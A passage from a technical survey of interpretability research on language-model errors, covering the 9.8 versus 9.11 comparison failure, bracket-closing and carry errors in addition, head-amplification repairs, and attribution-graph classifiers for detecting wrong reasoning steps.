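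The proposed reason for the threshold doesn't work either. Sandoval argues that a correct comparison needs five particular sparse-autoencoder features and that each even head contributes to two or three of them. On this account, eight heads guarantee all five features, while seven guarantee only four. But a set of seven can still activate all five without being guaranteed to. Suppose one head is enough to activate a feature. If every set of eight heads activates all five features, then at most seven of the 16 heads can lack any given feature, so at most one set of seven misses it. Across the five features, at most five sets of seven miss any feature. Nearly all of the 11,440 possible sets of seven should therefore succeed, but Sandoval reports that they all fail.

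The feature labels are unreliable too. The preprint describes feature 25523 at layer 10 as a detector of the question-and-answer format and reports that it is 1.53 times as active in the failing run. At layer 13, it describes a feature with the same index and nearly the same ratio as a number processor. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so features with the same index in different layers are unrelated, and one of the two reports is probably a mistake.

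Other studies of attention heads have found less tidy patterns. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) identifies 59 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as important for mathematical calculation and describes them as organised by layer. *When Context Changes* (2026) examines a different error, in which the small model Pythia-160M reports an old value after the text has replaced it. The researchers ranked the heads on 43 pairs of prompts and tested the ranking on 53 others. Replacing the top 12 of 144 heads recovered 81% of the effect of replacing all of them, and adding more heads raised this to only about 86%. In another test, removing heads that promoted the old value corrected 38.4% of held-out errors, compared with 8.7% for random heads from the same layers. The effect of the heads was gradual and incomplete.

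### Repairing the comparison or copying the answer

Even if the attention patch at layer 10 corrects the answer for 9.8 and 9.11, it may not have repaired the comparison. The patched activations come from a donor run that answers the same question correctly. If those activations already favour 9.8 or the first number, the patch copies that answer into the failing run, which can then answer correctly without comparing the numbers. The reverse experiment has the same weakness, since it may copy the wrong answer.

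The control uses a donor run on a different question. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of number comparison, raises the related possibility that a patch changes the position a model selects rather than the value it represents. A donor whose second number is larger can distinguish between these possibilities, as the following predictions show.

| Donor question (successful format) | Question in the failing format | Answer if the patch restores comparison | Answer if the patch copies a position |
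|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 6.12 or 6.7 | 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 |
| 6.12 or 6.7 | 8.7 or 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 |

The first row is Sandoval's experiment, which cannot distinguish the two explanations. The second row can, except that an answer of 9.11 might also mean that the patch did nothing. The third row removes this ambiguity because the unpatched model compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly, so copying the position would make its answer wrong. If the patched model answered 6.7, that would mean the patch had copied the number itself. The experiment should use many such questions, match the prompts token by token, and include only donors that the model answers correctly.

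Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues used a control of this kind in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), with questions such as whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m. They patched in the number difference from one donor question and the unit difference from another, then checked whether the model gave the answer that the combination implied. In half of the cases, the answer should have stayed the same, so a patch that always changed it would have scored only 50%.

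An intervention can also fix nearly every error in a sample by pushing the model towards one answer. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied wrong plus and minus signs in long calculations. In Llama 3.3 70B, subtracting one direction from the running state turned 13 of 14 wrong minus signs into plus signs, in cases not used to find the direction. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. But the subtraction also made correct minus signs wrong, and it left all 72 correct plus signs intact, so it moved the model towards plus regardless of which sign was right. They found this only because they tested correct answers as well as errors. Sandoval describes two controls, but both concern a separate experiment on eight neurons.

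### How models represent and compare numbers

Sandoval builds on the work of Levy and Geva (2024), who found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent a number by its separate digits more accurately than by its overall value. They trained simple classifiers called probes to read each digit d from a model's activations as a point on a circle:

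circle(d) = (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

In Llama 3 8B, these probes recovered all the digits of a number with 91% accuracy, while a probe for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time. The team then moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which shifts the digit by 5 and should, for example, turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The digit code therefore affects the output, but it may not be the only code the model uses.

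A digit-wise code could make decimals difficult because the model has to align the digits after the decimal point from the left. To compare 9.8 with 9.11, it must match the 8 with the first 1 of 11. If it aligned them from the right, as with whole numbers, it would match the 8 with the second 1 and treat 11 as larger. But Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers, and a digit-wise code alone wouldn't explain why the prompt's format matters.

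Two other studies suggest that models treat numbers partly as strings of characters. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that models' ratings of the similarity between two whole numbers reflected both their numerical distance and the number of characters that differed. *MoMaTune* (2026) reports that seven pretrained models were weakly sensitive to place value. A thousandfold contrast in the input produced only a 1.12- to 2.14-fold difference in the measured response, whether the tokeniser separated every digit or kept up to three together.

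The mixed-notation experiments in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* suggest that a model may also represent which number is larger but fail to use that information. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly 55% of the time, while a probe on its activations was correct 95% of the time. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) gives causal evidence for such a gap. Patching the representation of a number's size in early layers shifted the answers by 2.8 percentage points, whereas the clear representations of size in late layers had no detectable effect on the comparison. That experiment changed only one direction at a time, so it could have missed an effect spread over several. These results make it plausible that a prompt's format could interfere with a comparison the model has already made, but none of them tests the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11.

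A third line of work suggests that models combine rough cues instead of calculating an exact difference. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, preferred one length over another. When the two lengths were nearly equal, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two simple cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. If Llama weighs conflicting cues about decimals in a similar way, a small change in the prompt could change its answer.

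The model failed on two of the five pairs in the preprint, and those are the only two that contain ".11", which hints that this ending matters. Its right answer on 8.7 and 8.12 counts against the idea that it simply compares the digits after the point as whole numbers. Closeness does not explain why it got that pair right and 9.8 and 9.11 wrong, since the larger number is about 7% or 8% greater than the smaller in both pairs. An association with September 11 could explain the error on 9.11 but not the one on 10.11, and five pairs are too few to support any general rule.

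### Choosing between the diagnoses

| | Bible-verse neurons | Attention heads in layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed cause | Irrelevant associations with the numbers | Interference from the prompt's format |
| Intervention | Set 500 neurons to zero | Copy attention from a successful run |
| Questions tested | 1,280 | 5, of which 2 showed the error |
| Errors repaired | About half | 1 of 2 |
| Main comparison | Random neurons | Other layers and odd-numbered heads |
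| Main alternative explanation | A bias towards shorter numbers | A copied answer |

The Bible-verse explanation has much better support, despite the bias in its test set. No one appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of Sandoval's findings. The preprint links to its code, but its links to the saved activations and an online demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME".

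Both diagnoses could be true. In each layer, attention runs before the feed-forward block, so the heads in layer 10 can influence neurons in that layer and later ones. In the failing format, the heads might pass on information that activates the Bible-verse neurons. The heads and neurons could also be separate causes, with the neurons making the error more likely in every format and the heads adding to it in some.

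An experiment to decide between these possibilities would use several hundred pairs in both orders and both formats, including pairs such as 9.8 and 9.85, in which the longer number is larger. Researchers would take the attention patches from different questions. They would measure accuracy with no intervention, with the Bible-verse neurons set to zero, with the attention patch, and with both, then repeat the patch while holding those neurons at their unpatched values. If the heads cause the error through those neurons, the error should return. If the answers stay correct, the heads must affect them by another route. If the patch fails when the donor question changes, the second diagnosis would have no repaired comparison to explain.

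## Bracket and addition errors studied across models

Both diagnoses of the 9.11 error come from one small model, and one of them relies on five questions. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler mistake, closing the wrong number of brackets in a line of code, in seven models. They used different prompts to find the cause and to test the repair. They conclude that the models contain a few parts that reliably favour the right answer, but that many unreliable parts outweigh them. Amplifying the reliable parts raised some models' accuracy from 0% to about 100%.

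### One line of code at four depths

The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to three models with about 7 billion. Every prompt is a comment asking for a number to be printed, such as 454, followed by an unfinished line of Python. The simplest line is "print(454", the next is "print(str(454", and the longest has three nested calls to "str", so the model has to close one, two, three or four brackets. Each of these endings is a single token, so the model can finish the line in one step by picking the right one. It could also split the ending, for example by writing "))" twice, but the team found that models that did this hardly ever succeeded.

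For each depth, the team generated 350 training, 150 development and 150 test prompts with random three-digit numbers. They used the training prompts only to choose which parts to amplify, and never changed the models' weights. All seven models were almost perfect with one or two brackets, but their accuracy varied widely with three and four.

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
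| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Prompts of the same depth differ only in the number, which does not affect the answer. This is probably why so many scores are close to 0% or 100%.

### Scoring each part separately

To see which tokens each attention head or neuron favours, the team applied the logit lens to its output alone:

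s_c = h_c W_U

Here h_c is the vector that part c adds to the running state at the last position, W_U is the matrix that converts the final running state into logits, and s_c is the resulting list of scores. A part is correct on a prompt if its score for the right ending is at least as high as its scores for the other three endings.

This method ignores all earlier steps, including how a head obtained its information. Rai and colleagues argue that reconstructing the full computation is very laborious even for simple tasks, and that earlier steps can affect the answer only through these final contributions. However, the method can find a head that promotes the wrong ending without explaining why. The head itself may be faulty, or an earlier part of the model may have passed it the wrong count.

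Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate at exactly one depth, six at two depths and one at all four. The team says a part implements a "sound mechanism" if it is at least 70% accurate at more than one depth. This is a sensible minimum, because a head that always favoured four brackets would score 100% at that depth without using the prompt.

The head that succeeded at all four depths is head 0 in layer 30, which attends mainly to the first function name, "print". It was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. This comparison probably overstates the head's advantage, because the head only had to rank four endings while the model chose from its whole vocabulary. Still, the head's output shows that the model usually had the information it needed when it made a mistake.

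Neurons are less flexible than heads. If v is a neuron's fixed output vector and m is its activation, its token scores are m(vW_U). Changing m can scale these scores or reverse the ranking of tokens, but it can't otherwise reorder them. Neuron 11 in CodeLlama's layer 19 has ")" among its ten lowest-ranked tokens and both ")))" and "))))" among its top 50. When the prompt needs one bracket, the neuron's average activation is −1.04, which reverses the ranking and promotes ")". When the prompt needs four, the average is 1.29, which promotes "))))" but also the wrong answer ")))". The team calls this "noisy promotion".

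The formula also explains why the team found no neuron that worked at three or four depths. A neuron can favour only the top or bottom ending in its fixed ranking of the four. Heads don't have this limit, because a head's output vector can change direction with the prompt, but most heads were unselective too. When the team counted every ending that a component promoted strongly, they found that some components regularly promoted the right one, but all of those often promoted wrong ones too.

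### Amplifying the reliable heads

The team's repair, RASteer, ranks parts by the number of depths at which they are reliable, then by how consistently and selectively they promote the right ending. It multiplies the outputs of the top k parts by a factor α between 1.1 and 2.0, which the team chose on the development prompts. If contributions simply add up, the effect is

new lead = old lead + (α − 1) × R

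where R is the total lead that the chosen parts give the right answer. Suppose the right ending trails by 1.0 and the chosen heads favour it by 2.0. An α of 1.5 produces a tie, and an α of 2.0 gives the right ending a lead of 1.0.

With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% at every depth, except GPT-2 Small with four brackets. GPT-2 XL needed only five heads to go from 0% to 100% with three brackets, and ten to reach about 100% with four. Amplifying neurons was much less effective, and amplifying 60 of them made no difference to GPT-2 XL with three brackets.

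The team amplified the same heads at all four depths, and accuracy with one and two brackets stayed almost perfect. RASteer must therefore do more than bias the models towards longer endings, whereas the test of the Bible-verse neurons couldn't rule out a similar bias.

The evidence for the diagnosis is less complete than the evidence for the repair. The equation shows that enough amplification can overcome any deficit, whatever its cause. Showing that unreliable parts cause the errors would require weakening those parts and checking whether the errors disappear. The team reports no such experiment and no comparison with randomly chosen heads. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%, so a successful repair does not identify one set of heads as the mechanism.

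GPT-2 Small is a further problem for the diagnosis. Like GPT-2 Medium, it has one head that is accurate with four brackets, and the two models' best heads are about equally selective, but RASteer repaired only GPT-2 Medium. The team attributes the difference to an unexplored factor, so their measurements don't predict which models RASteer can repair.

They also compared RASteer with amplifying heads that activation patching had identified as important. The two methods did about equally well in models with more than a billion parameters, but the heads chosen by patching worked poorly in smaller ones. Patching was at a disadvantage because the team could build a circuit only from prompts that a model answered correctly, and no GPT-2 model answered any four-bracket prompts correctly. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also amplifying five heads that patching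 had found important at earlier positions reduced this to 4%.

To check for damage, the team ran the three largest models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, with 20 heads amplified. CodeLlama fell from 30.48% to 29.87% (one problem fewer), Pythia rose from 10.36% to 10.97% (one more), and Llama 2 rose from 11.58% to 17.07% (nine more). With up to 60 heads amplified, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points. These results show no sign of serious damage, but 164 problems are too few to detect a small loss. The check excludes all four GPT-2 models, which included the largest repairs, because they couldn't solve any HumanEval problems even without amplification.

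### From one template to real code

In the team's template, the number of brackets to close always equals the number of function calls, so a head could succeed by counting function names, or by measuring the distance back to "print", without keeping track of which brackets are open. Real code would expose such a shortcut. The line "print(max(len(a), len(b" contains four function calls but needs only three closing brackets, because the first "len" call is already closed. Real code also mixes round and square brackets, and puts brackets inside quoted text, where they don't count.

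The experiment shows that a model can contain the information for the right ending and still produce the wrong one, but it can't show how many bracket errors in real programs have this cause. The team acknowledges that synthetic data may have exaggerated how well RASteer works. The HumanEval results don't resolve these uncertainties, since the team doesn't say how many of the failures involved brackets.

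Another steering experiment on code shows why it matters to test on varied prompts. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), researchers adjusted the attention of a small Qwen model to make it preserve tests in the code it wrote. The method looked promising on five prompts, but on a more diverse set of 50, successes rose only from 7 to 10, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

Rai and colleagues also tried RASteer on arithmetic with two whole numbers, amplifying 30 heads.

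| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

The largest gain was 20.25 percentage points, for Pythia's multiplication. About three-quarters of the errors remained, and no other result in the table removed a larger share. GPT-2 XL did not improve on three of the four operations.

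### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Arithmetic may be harder to repair because the models don't seem to have a single part that works out the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and concluded that they rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to even numbers, a particular remainder or certain digits. The answer 158 gets the highest score because many of these neurons raise its score.

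The team used activation patching to select the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, separately for each operation. An automated test matched 91% of them to at least one heuristic. To test whether the heuristics matter, the team switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions where the heuristic applied, and by less on other questions. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because several unrelated heuristics support each answer.

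To find out why the model fails on some questions, Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 that it answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the failed questions, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The researchers conclude that the model fails because its heuristics promote the right answer too weakly, not because it lacks heuristics.

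This explanation is limited because, if these neurons provide most of the support for an answer, weak support for the correct answer is almost the same as getting the question wrong. The comparison doesn't measure support for the wrong answer, and it can't predict which sums the model will get wrong. The team also built the circuit only from questions that the model answered correctly, so it may omit parts that matter mainly when the model fails.

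Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture instead of steering. RASteer's modest results on arithmetic are consistent with this. Amplifying a few heads can't help much if the correct answer depends on thousands of neurons that each cover only some numbers.

### Chains of carries in a tiny model

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) could predict which sums a far simpler model would get wrong. They trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for carries from columns it has not yet reached.

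According to their analysis, the model computes a typical digit from three columns. One head adds the two digits in the current column. Another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or sums to exactly 9. A third checks whether the column to the right of that one produces a carry. The feed-forward block then combines the results, although the researchers did not confirm this step by experiment.

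This rule can pass a carry across one column that sums to 9, as in 45 + 55 = 100. It can't pass a carry across two such columns, as in 445 + 555 = 1000, because the carry starts too far to the right. Quirke and Barez report that the model struggled with these chains, as did a second model they trained from a different random start. They present the failure as a prediction that experiments confirmed, but they also describe seeing it in the training curves, so it is unclear how much of the analysis they did before they saw the failure.

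A simple calculation supports their rule. Two random digits sum to 9 with probability 0.10 and to 10 or more with probability 0.45. A carry that has to cross two or more 9s can start in any of three columns of a five-digit sum, and these cases can't overlap, so

P(failure) = 3 × 0.45 × 0.10² = 1.35%

The rule should therefore be right on 98.65% of random sums. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), gives the one-layer model's accuracy as 99%.

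The follow-up is also inconsistent. It reports that the one-layer model answers 0901 to 555 + 446, but the published rule gives a different wrong answer. A model would produce 0901 if it checked for a carry only one column to the right.

| Rule | Answer to 555 + 446 | Random five-digit sums answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact addition | 1001 | 100% |
| Look two columns to the right | 0001 | 98.65% |
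| Look one column to the right | 0901 | About 83% |

The reported accuracy fits the two-column rule, but the reported answer fits the one-column rule. Checking the model's answers on a few hundred carry chains would settle which rule is right, and would test the diagnosis more strictly than counting errors does.

Quirke and colleagues fixed the problem by training new models with two or three layers and more examples of carry chains. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The extra layers were probably important, since the data for the one-layer model had already included additional chains. In the accurate models, each column has one of three states: 0 for no carry, 1 for a carry and U for uncertain, when the digits sum to 9. The model resolves a U by looking at the state of the column to its right:

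combine(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

A control experiment in one five-digit model supported this account. The team kept only the 48 of the model's 152 parts that they had linked to the algorithm and replaced the rest with their averages. The model kept 94% of its accuracy, but it kept none when the team retained 48 random parts instead.

### Borderline carries in larger models

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, located the neurons that add a carried one in small models and found suggestive evidence of the same process in three general-purpose language models with 7 billion parameters.

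Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B look only one column ahead when adding. If so, the models should have trouble with the first digit of a three-digit sum when the tens digits add up to 9, because the carry then depends on the units. In tests on five sets of 100 sums, the models did poorly only on the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9. One set contained sums such as 246 + 155, where the units produce a carry, and the other contained sums such as 256 + 142, where they don't.

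The team assumed that the models guess in these cases, and calculated that they should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97.12%, or 98.04% when the prompt included a worked example, and Mistral scored 94.60% without the example and 97.46% with it. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. If the digits are evenly distributed, a sum of 9 occurs in 10% of cases, so guessing would give an accuracy of 95%, which Gemma exceeded in both tests. Even if all its errors in the worked-example test fell on sums of 9, Gemma got about 80% of those sums right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have had some information about the units.

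A more gradual account would explain this. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ is the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. The model's estimate of Φ is noisy, so the model makes mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. This includes carry chains. For the first digit of 445 + 555, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1.000, while for 445 + 554 it is 0.999, so a tiny error in the estimate can change the carry.

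The two accounts predict different errors on simple sums. In both 250 + 140 and 256 + 142, the tens digits sum to 9, so a model that guessed whenever this happened would make as many errors on one as on the other. If noise is the cause, the second sum should be harder, because its Φ is 0.98 rather than 0.90. Noise should also cause some errors on 250 + 150, where Φ is 1, even though looking one column ahead is enough to find the carry.

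Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the model's activations, and report that checking whether the two were consistent let them detect and correct many errors. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used probes to predict, with over 90% accuracy, whether a model's answer to a three-digit sum was right, then asked the model to redo only the steps the probes flagged. These methods could be useful in practice, but they leave the faulty mechanism unchanged. A probe may also do part of the calculation itself, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already computed the right answer.

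Borderline carries also caused errors in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits to add. They attributed 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to either misaligning the two numbers or carrying incorrectly, where the model carried when a column summed to 9 or failed to carry when it summed to 10. Claude made mostly carrying errors, while misalignment was more common in the other two. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three.

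These results come only from the models' answers, so they don't show that the internal mechanism is the same as in the small models. Even one model may use different methods for different sums. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a simple formula predicted how two models' accuracy on addition fell as the numbers became longer, but it failed completely for Gemini Pro. The formula fitted when the prompt made Gemini Pro follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure. The researchers suspect that the model had been choosing different methods for different lengths. If so, a circuit found on short sums might not explain its errors on long ones.

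## Predicting reasoning errors from attribution graphs

Sun and colleagues' probes could flag wrong sums but could not explain how the mistakes arose. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tried to do both with attribution graphs in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, first posted in October 2025. They built a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, trained a classifier to judge from the graph whether the step was correct, and then used the graphs to choose features to change. The classifier found arithmetic errors much better than simple measures of confidence did, but it did poorly on other kinds of problem. Their evidence that the graphs explain the errors consists of two repaired calculations.

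### Four stages

The model was again Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each of its 32 feed-forward layers, the team trained a transcoder with 131,072 features, of which at most 128 could be active on any token. They then replaced the layers with the transcoders and did the rest of the analysis on the modified model.

The team next built a graph at the last token of each reasoning step, tracing influence back from the most probable next tokens. With 128 active features in each of 32 layers, one token has 4,096 active features, and a solution of 100 tokens has about 400,000. Each graph could hold at most 4,096 of them. The team then pruned each graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

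In the third stage, they summarised each graph as a list of numbers. Some describe the graph as a whole, such as how many features it contains and how confident the model is about the next token. Others describe how active and influential the features are, and how many are active in each layer. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as the density of its connections and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. The list doesn't include what each feature represents, so the classifier can't distinguish a feature for multiplication from one for music.

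Finally, the team trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. They used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

The researchers used three sets of problems: Boolean expressions built from "True" and "False", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. For the Boolean and arithmetic sets, they kept a step only if an automatic check and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed on whether it was correct. For the word problems, they relied on the larger model alone. Human annotators agreed with that model on 84.1% of about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, and with each other on 87.3%. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution.

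### Scores and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues report three measures. AUROC is the probability, as a percentage, that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100. AUPR averages the classifier's precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, as the threshold moves from catching few errors to catching all of them. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the error rate. The third measure is the share of correct steps that the classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

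| | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Wrong steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC (best baseline) | 75.87 (58.81) | 92.47 (76.45) | 70.17 (62.55) |
| AUPR (best baseline) | 0.97 (0.38) | 28.92 (5.59) | 14.3 (10.80) |
| Correct steps flagged at 95% detection (best baseline) | 79.17% (88.42%) | 37.09% (63.33%) | 79.61% (86.34%) |
| False alarms per error caught | About 420 | 32 | 12 |
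| False alarms per error caught, flagging at random | About 500 | 82 | 14 |

The last two rows are calculated from the error rates. In 100,000 arithmetic steps, about 1,200 are wrong and 98,800 are right. At 95% detection, the classifier catches 1,140 of the wrong steps and also flags 37.09% of the right ones, which is about 36,600. The ratio is

(0.3709 × 98,800) / (0.95 × 1,200) ≈ 32

On arithmetic, a person checking the flagged steps would therefore read about 33 for each error found, compared with about 83 if steps were flagged at random. The classifier saves very little work on word problems. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

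Reasoning errors are hard for any detector to flag reliably because they are rare. A detector that correctly classified 90% of right steps and 90% of wrong steps would still raise about nine false alarms for each arithmetic error it caught.

The choice of classifier also makes some difference. A random forest, another method that combines decision trees, would reduce the false alarms on arithmetic from 32 to about 26. Simple logistic regression had a higher AUROC than gradient boosting on both Boolean and word problems, although the Boolean difference means little because the test set contained only about 50 wrong steps.

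### Weak probes and easy steps

Energy, the strongest baseline on arithmetic, is a confidence score computed from all of the model's logits. Like most of the baselines, it needed no labelled examples, whereas the graph classifier learned from about 124,000 labelled arithmetic steps. The two trained probes, which read the model's activations averaged over a step, are a fairer comparison. They scored only about 54 on arithmetic, barely better than guessing.

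That is surprisingly low, since Sun and colleagues got much better results with similarly simple probes, although they used a balanced set of sums and a small Gemma model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a complete solution would be wrong, and report an AUROC of 81 for the same Llama model. On Boolean and word problems, Zhao and colleagues' probes worked best at layer 0, where the vectors represent tokens before any processing. Their probes may have missed a signal that better ones would have found, possibly because they averaged activations over the whole step, while Sun's team read them at the equals sign, just before the answer. Zhao's team also tried the last token of each step and got slightly worse results.

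Some of the classifier's success might also come from recognising steps that are almost never wrong. Word-problem solutions contain introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step", and the judging model had instructions to mark them correct. Suppose that half of all correct steps were of this kind, and that a classifier always ranked them as least suspicious but guessed on everything else. Its AUROC would be

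0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75

which is higher than the 70.17 reported for word problems. Scoring only the steps that contain a calculation would remove this effect. The weak results of the probes count somewhat against it, since a working probe should also recognise such phrases.

The team ruled out one shortcut, which was measuring the length of the expression. Longer expressions produce more errors, so a classifier could do well from length alone. But the graph classifier kept its advantage over the baselines when the team tested it separately on expressions with five, seven and ten operators.

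### Moving the classifier to other problems

To see whether the classifier had learned a general sign of faulty reasoning, the team trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the others. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| Word problems | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
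| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic fell to 57.04 on word problems, below the energy baseline, even though solving a word problem involves arithmetic. Only one of the six transfers beat the best baseline, and only by about three points. Two scores were below 50, meaning the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more likely to be errors than incorrect ones.

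This is unusually direct evidence that a diagnosis can work only on the kind of problem it was trained on. The model, the transcoders and the graph-building method stayed the same, and only the problems changed. Testing on held-out examples did not reveal this limit, because the held-out arithmetic steps came from the same generator as the training steps. On word problems, the classifier did worse than a confidence formula that needs no training, despite its score of 92.47 on arithmetic.

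Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have distinct computational patterns. The transfer results are consistent with this, but a difference in scale between the tasks could also produce them. A decision tree splits at fixed values, for example by flagging a step if its graph has more than 900 features. If word problems generally produce larger graphs, nearly all of their steps will fall on the same side of that split, so the split will no longer separate correct steps from incorrect ones. Rescaling each measure within each set of problems before the test would help separate the two explanations. If transfer improved greatly, errors in the different tasks would have more in common than the table suggests.

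Training on all three sets restored performance on arithmetic and word problems, but the score on Boolean problems remained about ten points below the specialised classifier's. Even where the combined classifier did well, it may not have found a common pattern, because it could have recognised the type of problem from the size of the graph and applied a separate rule to each type. Training on two sets and testing on the third would show whether variety in training helps with unfamiliar problems.

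The same limitation appeared when He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, applied the method to lines of code written by a small Gemma model. Classifiers trained and tested on the same language had AUROCs of 79.89 for Python, 72.21 for C++ and 68.06 for Java. Those tested on a different language scored between 53.18 and 62.15, although the tasks were equivalent. The team call this robust generalisation because every classifier beat a baseline that used the probability of the model's top token. But another baseline scored 59.07 on C++, slightly above the classifier trained on Python and almost level with the one trained on Java.

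*CodeCircuit* is probably not an independent replication, since both papers list a Zheng Zhao of the University of Edinburgh as a lead author. The papers also disagree about how the graphs of correct and wrong steps differ. In the original study, wrong steps form a dense group within the wider spread of correct ones, so a wrong step usually resembles many correct steps. This would help explain the false alarms. *CodeCircuit* reports the opposite, with correct steps grouped inside the spread of wrong ones, yet calls this consistent with the earlier finding.

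No independent team appears to have repeated the original experiment. A related study, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), compares the average structure of graphs for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers to questions about images.

A detector can transfer better when it measures a specific quantity. Sun and colleagues also applied their probes, without retraining, to the addition steps of word problems, where they detected errors with over 80% accuracy. Some of these probes compare the digit that the model is about to write with the correct digit, and the model may represent each of these in much the same way wherever an addition occurs. But the test was easier than the one for the graph classifier, because the model had to write every step as an equation and the problems involved only addition. When the team asked the model to redo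 the flagged steps, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and didn't make any correct ones wrong.

### Cheaper detectors

Attribution graphs are slow to build. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that each graph takes from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. At 30 seconds each, graphs for all 290,795 steps in the three sets would take about 100 days on one machine. Zhao and colleagues therefore present their method as a scientific instrument rather than a practical way to check a model's output.

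Several methods that require less computation use the attention weights instead, treating tokens as points in a network and attention as the connections between them. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) calculated statistics of this network for whole mathematical proofs and used a single threshold to separate valid proofs from invalid ones. Accuracy was 83% to 86% across seven models when the statistic, layer and threshold were chosen using separate data.

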